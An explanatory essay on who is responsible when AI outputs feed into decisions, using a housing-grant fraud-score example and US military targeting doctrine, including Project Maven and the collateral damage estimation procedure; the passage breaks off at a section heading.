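# Who Is Responsible When an AI Output Is One Input Among Many in a Decision

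## Responsibility, accountability and the argument for a human decision

Organisations make many of their most important decisions in stages. One person gathers information, another writes it up and someone more senior signs, and software now often contributes a score, ranking or recommendation at one or more stages. A series like this, in which each stage's output feeds the next and the last stage produces an action, is called a decision pipeline. When the action turns out to be wrong and people ask who is responsible, governments and armed forces commonly reply that a human approved it. Military targeting is a good place to examine that reply because armed forces write down their stages, their estimates of civilian harm and the ranks that may approve a strike, and because mistakes such as the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, lead to inquiries.

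Suppose a city housing office pays emergency grants to people who are about to lose their homes. A contractor's software gives every application a fraud score from 0 to 100. One applicant scores 91, because the software has merged her file with the file of another woman who has the same name and owes the city money. A caseworker phones her. She tells him she has never lived at the address in the file. He has already seen the score and doesn't believe her, so he writes "address history inconsistent" and leaves her denial out of his note. A manager reads the score and the note, spends about a minute on them and signs the refusal. The applicant was entitled to the grant, and she loses her flat.

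### What "responsible" can mean

In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed how many meanings "responsible" has with a story that Johnson retells in *Responsibility*. A sea captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers. He gets drunk every night of the voyage and is responsible for the loss of the ship. He holds the winter storms responsible, but one court finds him criminally responsible for negligence and another finds him legally responsible for the loss of life and property. Nearly every sense of the word applies to the captain, but in the housing office the senses don't all apply to the same person.

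Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. In Johnson's example, a driver who runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack causes the crash, but nobody should blame her. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which builds on Hart's list, requires only that an actor be *a* cause, not the only or the most important one. Things and events can be causes too, so the contractor, the caseworker, the manager and the merged file are all causally responsible for the refusal.

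Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. For Porter and colleagues, someone who meets these conditions is the outcome's author and can fairly be asked for her reasons. She deserves blame only if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. In the housing office, the caseworker is the most likely candidate for blame. He heard the denial, could have written it down, and chose not to. The manager had the power to stop the refusal but never learned of the phone call. Whether she should have found out is harder to judge and depends on what a manager in her position could reasonably do.

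A role brings responsibilities, meaning the tasks and duties of the position, and these exist before anything has gone wrong. Here the manager is responsible for checking refusals, since the office has her sign them so that someone will check them. Porter and colleagues propose four tests of whether an organisation has assigned such a duty properly. The duty should be clear, it should suit the context, the person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not conflict with their other duties. If the manager must check every refusal and also clear two hundred files a day, her duty to check fails the fourth test and probably the third.

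Legal liability means that a party can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. Criminal liability generally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Negligence, which Porter and colleagues call the workhorse of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) in common-law countries, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm within the duty's scope that the breach caused. The law can also make an employer pay for an employee's wrongs, so the applicant might recover money from the city even though no one at the top of the city government saw her file. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for liability, while Johnson describes strict liability as applying even to a party with no causal connection to the harm. Her example is a company that sells a defective product after taking every care, which fits Porter and colleagues'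 view better because the company did make the product.

Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot have duties, incur liability or deserve blame. No legal system treats it as a person, and it cannot choose to act differently.

### Accountability

Accountability concerns what happens afterwards. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed defining it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify her conduct. The forum can question her and pass judgment, and she may face consequences.

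Suppose the applicant complains to an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies. The ombudsman is the forum, and the manager, whose name is on the letter, is the actor. The ombudsman can send for the file, ask her why she signed and find that the refusal was improper. If she were free to ignore the questions, there would be no accountability in Bovens's sense. Publishing the software's error rates would not be enough either. Bovens counts transparency as a precondition for accountability because it may give a forum the information it needs, but publishing figures does not oblige anyone to explain a decision to a forum.

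Scholars dispute whether sanctions belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens thinks they do, but he requires only that consequences be possible, since a forum that hears a good explanation may rightly impose none. The consequences can be informal, as when an official has to explain herself in front of television cameras. They can also come from someone other than the forum. Ombudsmen, for example, usually cannot enforce their findings, so a parliament presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency.

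People also use "accountable" as a compliment, for officials who behave openly and fairly. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this virtue from the mechanism just described, and the two can diverge: a scrupulous manager may work in an office where nobody can call her to account. Blame and accountability can diverge as well. The manager may face the ombudsman, explain what she had in front of her and leave with her record intact, while the caseworker, who did more wrong, never has to answer a question. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for deserving blame. Here the word keeps Bovens's meaning.)

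An ombudsman facing this office must also decide whom to question. Bovens describes how hard it is for outsiders to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which scholars call the problem of many hands, and he lists four ways around it. A forum can hold to account the organisation, its highest official, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers individual accountability the most morally adequate. It also takes the most work, because someone has to establish what each person did.

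### Support systems, autonomous weapons and the loop

The housing office's software is an AI decision support system, meaning it uses AI to find, rank, summarise or recommend but leaves the formal decision to a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes such systems, which armed forces also use, from autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. An autonomous weapon works at the moment of attack, while a support system can contribute much earlier, when analysts list possible targets, and again later, when they assess the damage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack the civilian unless something prevents it, but if a support system makes the same mistake, a person has to accept the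 output and act on it before anyone is harmed.

The same equipment can fall on either side of the line. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. The modes differ in how the crew has configured the system and under what orders.

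People usually describe the human's position in relation to a decision "loop". *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) sets out three arrangements. With a human *in* the loop, the system does not act until a person authorises it. With a human *on* the loop, the system can detect targets and fire on them by itself while a person supervises, perhaps with a brief chance to veto. With the human *off* the loop, the system finds and attacks targets with no human involvement or oversight. The first two differ in what happens if the person does nothing, because the action goes ahead only when she is on the loop. The housing manager is in the loop because no refusal goes out without her signature. If refusals went out at midnight unless she cancelled them, she would be on it.

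People in the loop can have very different amounts to decide. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, describes a drone that alerts its operators to objects of interest and leaves people to fly out and bomb them, and then imagines a drone that also proposes how to shoot at them. Both require a person to act before an attack, but the second leaves that person only the decision to approve or deny the plan.

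### Three rules of the law of war

In war, the law supplies much of the standard by which a forum would judge the person who approved an attack. Three rules of the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, matter most here, and the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) presents them in the order used below. Distinction, which the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law calls the basic rule governing attacks, obliges the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target would also harm civilians. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, state that the rule prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete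 and direct military advantage anticipated". They find it binding as customary law in both international and internal conflicts. The rule depends on what the attacker expected, so the number of dead cannot by itself establish whether an attack was lawful. The rule of precautions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to limit civilian harm.

### The argument in five premises

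The person whose consent a pipeline needs before it acts is the approver. In targeting this is usually the commander with authority to order the strike. Spelled out, the argument that human approval secures accountability has five premises:

1. An identifiable person decides.
2. That person's decision makes a difference to what happens.
3. That person can know enough to judge.
4. That person is able to refuse.
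5. Someone else can find out what happened, judge the person and impose consequences.

If all five hold, the argument concludes, someone answers for the action, however many people and programs contributed to it.

In the argument's premises, the identifiable person is Bovens's actor, and the "someone else" is his forum. An actor and a forum with the right powers are enough for accountability in Bovens's narrow sense. The other three premises bear on whether the forum's judgment is deserved. The premise that the decision makes a difference is a claim about causes, while knowledge and the ability to refuse are conditions of moral responsibility. It would be unjust for a court to question, condemn and punish an approver who had no means of knowing that the target was a school, even though this would fit Bovens's definition of accountability.

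In the housing office, the premises would be roughly these. The manager's name is on the refusal. If she had not signed, the applicant would have received the money. The file in front of her contains enough to reveal the mistake. She can send the file back without suffering for it, and the ombudsman can obtain the score, the note and a record of the phone call. She can have "enough to judge" without having all the information or knowing how the software calculates a score. "Able to refuse" means more than having a box to tick, and Porter and colleagues put the condition in terms of what a person could *practically* have chosen.

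The argument appeals partly because it addresses the problem of many hands. A rule that a named person must approve establishes who will answer to the forum before anything has gone wrong, using existing institutions such as signing authority and the chain of command. The rule may also improve decisions. Bovens observes that officials who expect a forum's criticism adjust their conduct in advance, and an approver who knows she may have to explain a strike has a reason to examine it closely. The law also supports requiring a human decision, since a court can try a commander but not a program, and *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) argues that the law of war presupposes capacities for judgment that current AI systems lack.

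Many institutions rely on a human decision. Holland Michel reports that militaries often say responsibility rests ultimately with whoever holds command authority, whether a human, a machine or a mixed team carried out the order. Bode describes keeping a human in or on the loop as a common regulatory approach to algorithmic decisions in and beyond the military. Porter and colleagues note that hospitals that use AI recommendations rely on the clinician as a final safeguard. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says almost everyone agrees that a human should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI systems should not have authority to launch them. Keating suggests that people imagine this human as someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computerised warning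 of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on to his superiors.

Diplomatic texts state a more limited principle, that responsibility and accountability rest with humans and cannot pass to a machine. Blanchard and Bruun cite a United Nations General Assembly resolution and the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI, among others, for this principle. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, likewise holds that responsibility in warfare "remains a human affair". One can accept the principle and still doubt the five premises, because it rules out holding the software responsible without settling which human should answer.

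## How a target passes from data to strike

To decide which human should answer for a strike, we need to know who did what leading up to it. Much of the American process is public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase procedure, the joint targeting cycle, which commanders must follow unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) contains the same six phases, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is the counterpart for allied operations.

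The central figure is the joint force commander, who leads an operation that draws on more than one service. Component commanders run the air, land, maritime and special operations forces under this officer. Their staffs include intelligence analysts, planners and targeteers, who specialise in developing targets and working out how to strike them.

| Phase | Who does most of the work | What they hand on |
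|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives, guidance and intent | The joint force commander, under direction from the President and the Secretary of Defense | Priorities, and rules on who may validate and approve targets |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Intelligence analysts and targeteers | A folder on each target and a draft list in order of priority |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists in the components | Options for attack, with their estimated effects |
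| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | Component planners, then the joint force commander | An approved list and orders to units |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Units, operations centres and crews | The strike and reports on it |
| 6. Combat assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | An account of the damage and, sometimes, advice to attack again |

The phases overlap in practice, and staff often return to an earlier one.

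### A planned target

Suppose an enemy has been firing missiles at merchant ships and a US commander has orders to stop the attacks. In the first phase, the commander turns this objective into guidance on which kinds of target come first, what counts as adequate identification, and who may approve targets on the commander's behalf. Politicians may already have narrowed the choice. Ekelhof, a legal scholar who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners and attended targeting courses and exercises, describes in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) how NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies, before the alliance's version of the cycle begins. An analyst who now starts work on the enemy's missile force takes it as settled that the force is worth attacking.

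Target development begins with a whole system, which here might include launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores, command links and roads. Analysts ask how much each part matters and how quickly the enemy could repair or replace it. This can take many months. One analyst notices that lorries visit a warehouse near the port at night, connects this with an intercepted message, and records the warehouse as a missile store.

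Every later decision about the warehouse depends on that entry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary", so a building becomes a target because of what someone believes happens inside it. They warn that functions are often hard to discern and that analysts have to infer them from known facts. The analyst opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages, and other people add to it. Imagery specialists at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency may supply an outline of the building, and the National Security Agency may contribute intercepts. A command with too few analysts can ask organisations outside the region to do part of the work.

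Weapons specialists then work out how to attack. They look for the part whose loss would stop the warehouse from working, choose the type and number of weapons, and rule out options the force isn't authorized to use. They also estimate the effects, including harm to nearby civilians. Because their calculations start from the folder, they can correctly predict what a bomb will do to the roof and the houses across the road without learning that the building holds flour.

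By the fourth phase the folder is long, so targeteers condense it into a target brief. Planners assign aircraft and weapons and present a plan to their component commander. The joint force commander normally hears a summary of that plan, and can approve the draft target list, reject it or approve it with changes. Unless someone raises a doubt, the joint force commander treats the warehouse's purpose, the choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian harm as settled.

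Commanders vary in how closely they examine each target. In Ekelhof's account of NATO practice, advisers present fully developed targets to a board, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends them, for instance because the intelligence is too thin. The US doctrine also provides for a board, usually chaired by a deputy or a senior staff officer. The target list is the last of five items on the doctrine's model agenda, and the doctrine advises the board against becoming "over-involved in tactical-level decision making".

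Units then receive their orders and plan the mission in detail. For a planned target, the steps before the attack "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though the Joint Chiefs of Staff add that staff sometimes have to change or cancel those decisions. The force must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, but the crew sent to the warehouse would see a warehouse where their orders placed one.

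In the last phase, staff assess the damage, how the weapons performed and any harm to civilians, and the commander uses their findings to shape the next round of guidance. The bomb hit the right building, so the first report may well record a success. Ekelhof notes that civilian harm is not always apparent after an air attack and that finding it may require an assessment on the ground.

### Vetting, validation and the no-strike list

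A target must pass several checks between the analyst's entry and the commander's approval, and staff track its progress with a series of lists. The warehouse starts as a nomination for development and becomes a candidate once its folder meets the required standard. After validation, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if certain kinds of attack on it need further permission. The components then nominate targets from both lists for a set period, such as one day of air operations, and the commander approves a single list in order of priority.

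In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the commander's staff check whether analysts have understood a target's function. For the warehouse, they might ask whether the lorries could be carrying food. Ekelhof thinks it important to vet every target before anyone nominates it, since failing to could lead to mistaken and unlawful attacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional, and the commander asks for it when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have civilian as well as military uses. They argue that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take resources away from the riskiest cases. That is a reasonable way to ration scarce analysts, but it works only if somebody recognises the risk, and an analyst who is confident but wrong about the warehouse gives the commander no reason to request vetting.

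Validation tests whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fight. Ekelhof also lists questions about political and cultural sensitivity, likely collateral damage and the consequences of not attacking. A store of enemy missiles is a lawful target, so a board that reads "missile store" has good reason to validate the warehouse. Even a correct description can go out of date. In one of Ekelhof's examples, insurgents use a hospital as a command centre, but a week later they have moved it and local people are returning to the building.

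The no-strike list contains places and objects that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. Intelligence staff update it continually. If enemy troops occupy a listed school, the school may lose its legal protection, but the commander must still request its removal from the list before anyone can lawfully authorise a strike on it. A search of the list will miss a clinic that opened last year if nobody recorded it. In 2018 the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of the target folders shared one national database, whose contents replicated across hundreds of network nodes. A mistake there could reach both the people proposing a target and the people checking it.

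A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of targets and the assignment of forces, and must be immediately available to commanders throughout. The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. Legal advice also depends on the description in the folder, because the lawyer applies the law to facts that other people supplied.

### Targets found during operations

The warehouse is a deliberate target. Deliberate targeting draws on databases and folders that regional commands keep for their contingency plans, often long before a war. Some planned targets have a set time of attack, while others stay "on call" until forces locate them. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. A dynamic target may already be on a list, with no strike planned for that day, or it may be new, like a launcher that a drone crew spots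 on a road.

For dynamic targets, staff follow six steps: find (detect the target), fix (establish what and where it is), track (keep it in view), target (validate it and choose a weapon), engage (order the attack) and assess (look at the result). The same general intelligence standards apply as in deliberate targeting, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about the target before a strike. When one aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, its crew may find and identify a target at almost the same time and attack after "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

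A commander who orders a dynamic strike is often closer to the evidence than one who approves a list of targets, but has less time to question it. Deliberate targeting allows more checking, though some of the evidence may be months old. Armed forces can't always choose between the two. Ekelhof reports that NATO states ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. After that, forces mostly react to targets as they appear.

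### Who may order the strike

The authority to order a strike can move up or down the chain of command. A joint force commander may delegate approval of the target list to a subordinate. If the expected civilian harm exceeds the limits set for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The decision often moves down when a target poses an immediate danger or offers a valuable but brief opportunity. Only the joint force commander may designate a target as time-sensitive, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving the authority to attack it to the command post that has the best information and direct contact with the crews.

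Under doctrine, targeting is "a command function", and the joint force commander is "ultimately responsible" for validating targets. An intelligence agency's reply during vetting does not limit the commander's authority to attack. Its purpose is to clarify the risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". An agency's warning that the warehouse may hold food therefore does not stop the attack, and an agency that raises no objection does not take on any of the commander's responsibility.

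People who contribute earlier in the process are still responsible for their own roles. Intelligence staff have to maintain the no-strike list, trained and certified people normally produce the collateral damage estimate, and targeteers must understand the basics of targeting even if software does much of the work. When many organisations contribute, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the commander to name a single point of contact "for records and accountability". The analyst who misread the lorries may therefore have failed in their duty, and good records would show it. But the analyst had no authority to order a strike, and doctrine assigns that decision to someone who, in this case, had never seen the lorries.

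### Where AI enters

Targeteers used software long before the current generation of AI. By 2018 they had programs to match weapons to targets, estimate collateral damage, and model how losing a power grid would affect fuel production. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called such programs "decision support technology" and warned targeteers against relying on them for expertise. In one of their examples, a system delivers weather data automatically. The user may not know how reliable the data are or whether a specialist has reviewed them, and may accept a risk based on an expired forecast.

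Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, began with drone video, the start of the pipeline. Watching and reporting on a single drone's feed took at least three people, according to Ekelhof. Analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on tasks such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets, and they got through only 10 to 15 per cent of the material. The project's first task was to find software that could pick out and label relevant activity. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir joined soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since.

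The Maven Smart System, which came out of that project, combines many kinds of data. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes it as a mission control platform with a digital map, and CDO Magazine, a trade publication, reports that it analyses data from satellites, drones and other sensors to identify potential targets in real time. In *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, Stenson (2026) describes National Guard staff learning to use it with data ranging "from weather to troop locations". The problem that worried the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2018 can now arise when many kinds of data appear on the same screen.

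By March 2026 every combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or a global function, was using Maven, Bloomberg Government reports. In a memo of 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out to make Maven a programme of record, a status that brings stable funding, by the end of the fiscal year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had already passed $1 billion in May 2025. When the Pentagon appointed a new director for the programme in mid-2026, Vincent reported in *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) that some sources questioned Maven's early impact.

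Usage figures for the system are less reliable. Barrientos, in *Pentagon Locks in Palantir’s AI as Core Military Infrastructure*, reports more than 20,000 military users, more than 150 data sources and 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The article appeared on a consumer technology site, a weak source for such numbers. Even if the last figure is right, a "recommendation" could mean anything from flagging a vehicle for an analyst to proposing an attack with a particular weapon.

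AI can also take on work later in the cycle. A program could condense a target folder into a brief, as targeteers do now, but the commander reading the brief would not see what it left out. Another program could nominate or rank targets for the draft list. A third could match weapons to targets, extending calculations that specialists have already automated. Suppose that software detects the lorries, links them to the intercepted message, suggests "missile store", ranks the warehouse near the top and drafts the brief. A planner might be reassured that the five outputs agree, although all five depend on the same misreading of the lorries.

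### Control before AI

Ekelhof, writing when Project Maven was new, argued that people select targets over several phases, mostly before any weapon is involved, and that responsibility for critical decisions was already spread across the whole targeting cycle. Ekelhof was responding to a debate about autonomous weapons in which most participants thought of the "critical functions" that needed human control, selecting and attacking targets, as things a weapon does. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. This is one practitioner's estimate, and Ekelhof's argument doesn't depend on the exact number. The estimate is consistent with the warehouse example, where the analyst may have been the last person to think hard about what the building was for.

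Spreading the decisions out creates more chances to catch a mistake but also more chances to make one, especially when the people involved come from different services and countries and speak different languages. Each decision also limits the choices of those who come later. Ekelhof points out that software can limit later choices without being attached to a weapon, by determining which data an analyst sees or by labelling a vehicle as hostile. Ekelhof compares focusing on the weapon alone to doing a jigsaw puzzle while looking at one corner through a straw. Research on American drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which Ekelhof cites, found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire process, including planning and training, and not simply on the aircraft.

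Ekelhof thinks AI need not reduce human control. Software might find connections that people would miss and help commanders better understand what is happening, if armed forces think through how it changes everyone's work before they adopt it. In the warehouse case, for example, an investigator can ask the analyst why the lorries looked suspicious, and the analyst can answer or admit to having guessed. If a program made the connection, the investigator needs a record of what it used and someone who can interpret that record.

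The first premise of the argument for human approval was that an identifiable person decides, and this is true of the order to strike. Doctrine assigns the authority to approve a list, to task a unit and to engage a target, so an investigator should be able to establish who held each authority, even if three different officers did. But the officer who approved the attack on the warehouse decided only that the force should strike a missile store with a certain weapon, and that the expected harm to civilians was acceptable. Other people had already concluded that the warehouse was a missile store and estimated the harm, and nobody had thought the case doubtful enough to ask for vetting.

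## How expected civilian harm is estimated

The officer who approved the attack on the warehouse relied on other people's forecast of the harm it would do to civilians nearby. American analysts make this forecast, called the collateral damage estimate, by following the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). This is the newest public edition. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reports that commands now use a classified successor, so some details may have changed, though the formula in the 2015 edition is essentially the same as in the 2009 one.

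The procedure centres on five questions. Has anyone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within the weapon's reach? Could a different weapon, or a different use of the same one, avoid affecting them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause? Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must a higher level of command make the decision?

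### The five levels

To find out who is within the weapon's reach, an analyst takes a distance called the collateral effects radius from a table, measures it outwards from the target, and looks for anything civilian inside the resulting area. If the area contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can usually stop. Otherwise it is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon generally make the area smaller.

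| Level | What the analyst does | What ends the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Confirms that others have identified and validated the target, then searches the area that any conventional US weapon might affect | Nothing civilian and no special hazard: forces may use almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. Precision-guided munitions general analysis | Repeats the search with a radius for guided weapons as a class | Nothing civilian in the area: forces may use guided weapons only |
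| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Tests a particular warhead, fuze and means of delivery | Nothing civilian in the area: forces may use that warhead or one with a smaller radius |
| 4. Refined analysis | Usually assumes that the warhead bursts underground or inside the target, and considers how well nearby buildings resist blast | Nothing civilian in the area: forces may use that warhead under those conditions |
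| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimates casualties by day, by night and during special events | The analyst compares the estimates with a cut-off value, which determines who may approve the strike |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call Level 1 the most important and complex step. If nobody has identified the target, or it isn't a valid military target, the analyst must stop. Some targets need a Level 5 estimate no matter how carefully planners choose the weapon, including "dual-use" facilities, such as a power station that supplies both an army and a city, and places where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields. A park or other outdoor civilian site inside the Level 3 area also leads to Level 5, because people there have no walls to protect them.

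Each level adds restrictions, which have drawbacks. A delayed fuze reduces the danger from flying fragments but may also reduce the effect on the target, and a prescribed direction of approach may take an aircraft over enemy defences. The procedure is meant to help a commander weigh danger to civilians against danger to the mission and to friendly forces.

A "low" result means that the analyst's estimate of harm is below a limit chosen by officials, so civilians may still be at risk. At the first three levels, someone standing unprotected on open ground outside the area should have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At Level 4, the predicted structural damage to buildings from blast must be below 1 per cent.

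### The tables behind the estimate

The radius tables come from the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, a weapons-data body under the services' logistics commands. It draws on weapons tests, observations from combat and computer models, and issues new tables every year. Each radius covers the distance at which the warhead is dangerous plus an allowance for missing. The allowance combines two errors:

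total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

The delivery error is the radius around the aiming point within which 90 per cent of weapons should land. The target location error is the equivalent radius for the target's estimated coordinates. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so hypothetical errors of 8 metres and 6 metres give a total of 10 metres. The target location error measures only how precisely analysts know the coordinates, not whether they chose the right building. They could know the warehouse's position to within a metre and still be wrong about what it contains.

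The tables round radii up, which makes them more cautious. But they also assume rolling ground and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the true radius can be significantly larger on flat, open terrain.

At Level 4, the radius also depends on what the neighbouring buildings are made of, since a weak wall fails further from an explosion than a strong one. An analyst who can't identify a building's material uses an average value for "unknown" structures. Where construction varies, the analyst may work from the nearest building or the weakest one, or assess each separately. Using the weakest tends to produce a higher casualty estimate. Any of these approaches can be reasonable, but the analyst has to be consistent and tell the commander about the assumptions.

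For Level 5, a population table lists the expected number of people per 1,000 square feet in places such as schools, hospitals, offices, warehouses and stadiums. It has separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the tables, while the regional commands are responsible for the ones they use. Analysts can replace the table's figure for a particular building with one based on observation of that building, but the new figure is valid only while the observation continues.

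The analyst then calculates casualties for each affected building:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor represents the share of people in the affected area who are likely to be killed or injured. It can be only 1.0 or 0.25. For a guided weapon and people indoors, the analyst divides the radius in half. A building gets 1.0 if any part of it is in the inner half, and 0.25 if only the outer half touches it. People outdoors always get 1.0. The analyst adds up the results, includes any human shields or victims of toxic releases, and rounds up to a whole number.

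### A worked example

Suppose a civilian office building stands near the warehouse, with all values here invented. The building measures 100 by 80 feet and has four floors, for a total of 32,000 square feet. Half of it lies within the outer part of the weapon's radius, so the affected area is 16,000 square feet and the casualty factor is 0.25. The population table lists 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 1 by night.

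- By day: 16 × 4 × 0.25 = 16 casualties.
- By night: 16 × 1 × 0.25 = 4 casualties.

The rules of engagement set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value of 5. The night estimate is below that value, so the analyst reports a low estimate at Level 5 with the restriction "night attack only". The local commander may then approve an attack at night, but a daytime attack would need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that authority.

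Small changes in the inputs can change who must approve the strike. If one corner of the office building fell within the inner half of the radius, the casualty factor would become 1.0 and the estimates would rise to 64 by day and 16 by night. Both exceed 5, so the local commander could no longer approve the strike alone. If the corner stayed outside the inner half but the table gave 1.5 people per 1,000 square feet at night instead of 1, the night estimate would be 6, and a night strike would also need approval from a higher authority.

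The estimate alone cannot show whether the strike is proportionate, because the worksheet has columns for floor area, population and casualty factor but none for military advantage. Four civilian casualties might be excessive if the warehouse held a few obsolete rockets, and sixteen might not be if it held missiles that the enemy was about to fire at a crowded passenger ship. The legal test requires someone to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, whether the estimate is above or below the cut-off.

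The arithmetic used to estimate civilian harm can determine whether a higher commander must decide, but not whether the harm would be excessive. The wording of the procedure makes this easy to overlook. In their general list of questions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask about both, but for Level 5 they quote only the part about the higher commander.

### What the estimate leaves out

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, analysts do not count unknown passers-by, such as people walking or driving past, but they should include predictable crowds, such as those at a football match or a parade. Analysts also assume that the weapon works as designed and that the crew delivers it as planned, so the estimate does not cover a guidance failure that sends a bomb into the next street.

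The estimate also excludes secondary explosions, because nobody can predict them consistently. If the analysts are right that the warehouse is full of missiles, the explosion could reach people listed on the worksheet as being at a safe distance. The commander is supposed to consider this danger separately, without a number for it.

Forces also need no formal estimate before firing a tank's main gun or an aircraft's cannon of up to 105 millimetres, although the law of war still applies. In dynamic targeting, an aircrew or a forward observer may make a "field" estimate instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded mode that can increase risk. The field estimate is typically spoken, and someone should document it for later review. It usually goes no further than Level 3.

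Information can also be out of date. Commands should use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if a commander grants a waiver and intelligence gives no sign of change. A family could move into an empty building the day after an aircraft photographed it, and the image would still meet the standard.

### The assumption that the target is correct

The most serious omission comes from the first question, where the collateral damage analyst confirms that somebody else has identified the target rather than identifying it. The analyst then estimates the danger to everything around the target. The 2015 revision reworded the question to make this division of labour clearer.

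Suppose the target file describes a school as a barracks, and the school stands alone outside a town. At Level 1, the analyst finds a recorded identification, a valid military function and no civilian buildings nearby. The estimate is therefore low, and forces may use almost any conventional weapon without anyone calculating a casualty figure. This is true even if 200 children are in the classrooms, because the file classifies everyone inside the target as military.

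Suppose instead that the file correctly lists the building as a working school where enemy soldiers have set up a radio station, which makes it dual-use. Unless intelligence shows otherwise, the analyst must treat everyone in the affected part as a civilian and apply a casualty factor of 1.0. With 20,000 affected square feet and a hypothetical daytime density of 10 people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate is 200 civilian casualties. The children and the bomb are the same in both cases, but one entry in the file determines whether the commander sees that estimate or none.

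Analysts must outline a school or clinic on a military base as a separate facility and assume that it serves a protected purpose unless someone confirms otherwise. The rule helps only if somebody has noticed the building. An analyst who relies on an old record showing one continuous military compound would not know to apply it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff state in a footnote that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". The footnote dates from 2015 and gives no figures, but it suggests that the procedure focuses on something other than the main source of civilian harm. A commander who reads "low" learns that the surroundings are probably clear, assuming the target is what the file describes.

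### How armed forces have used cut-off values

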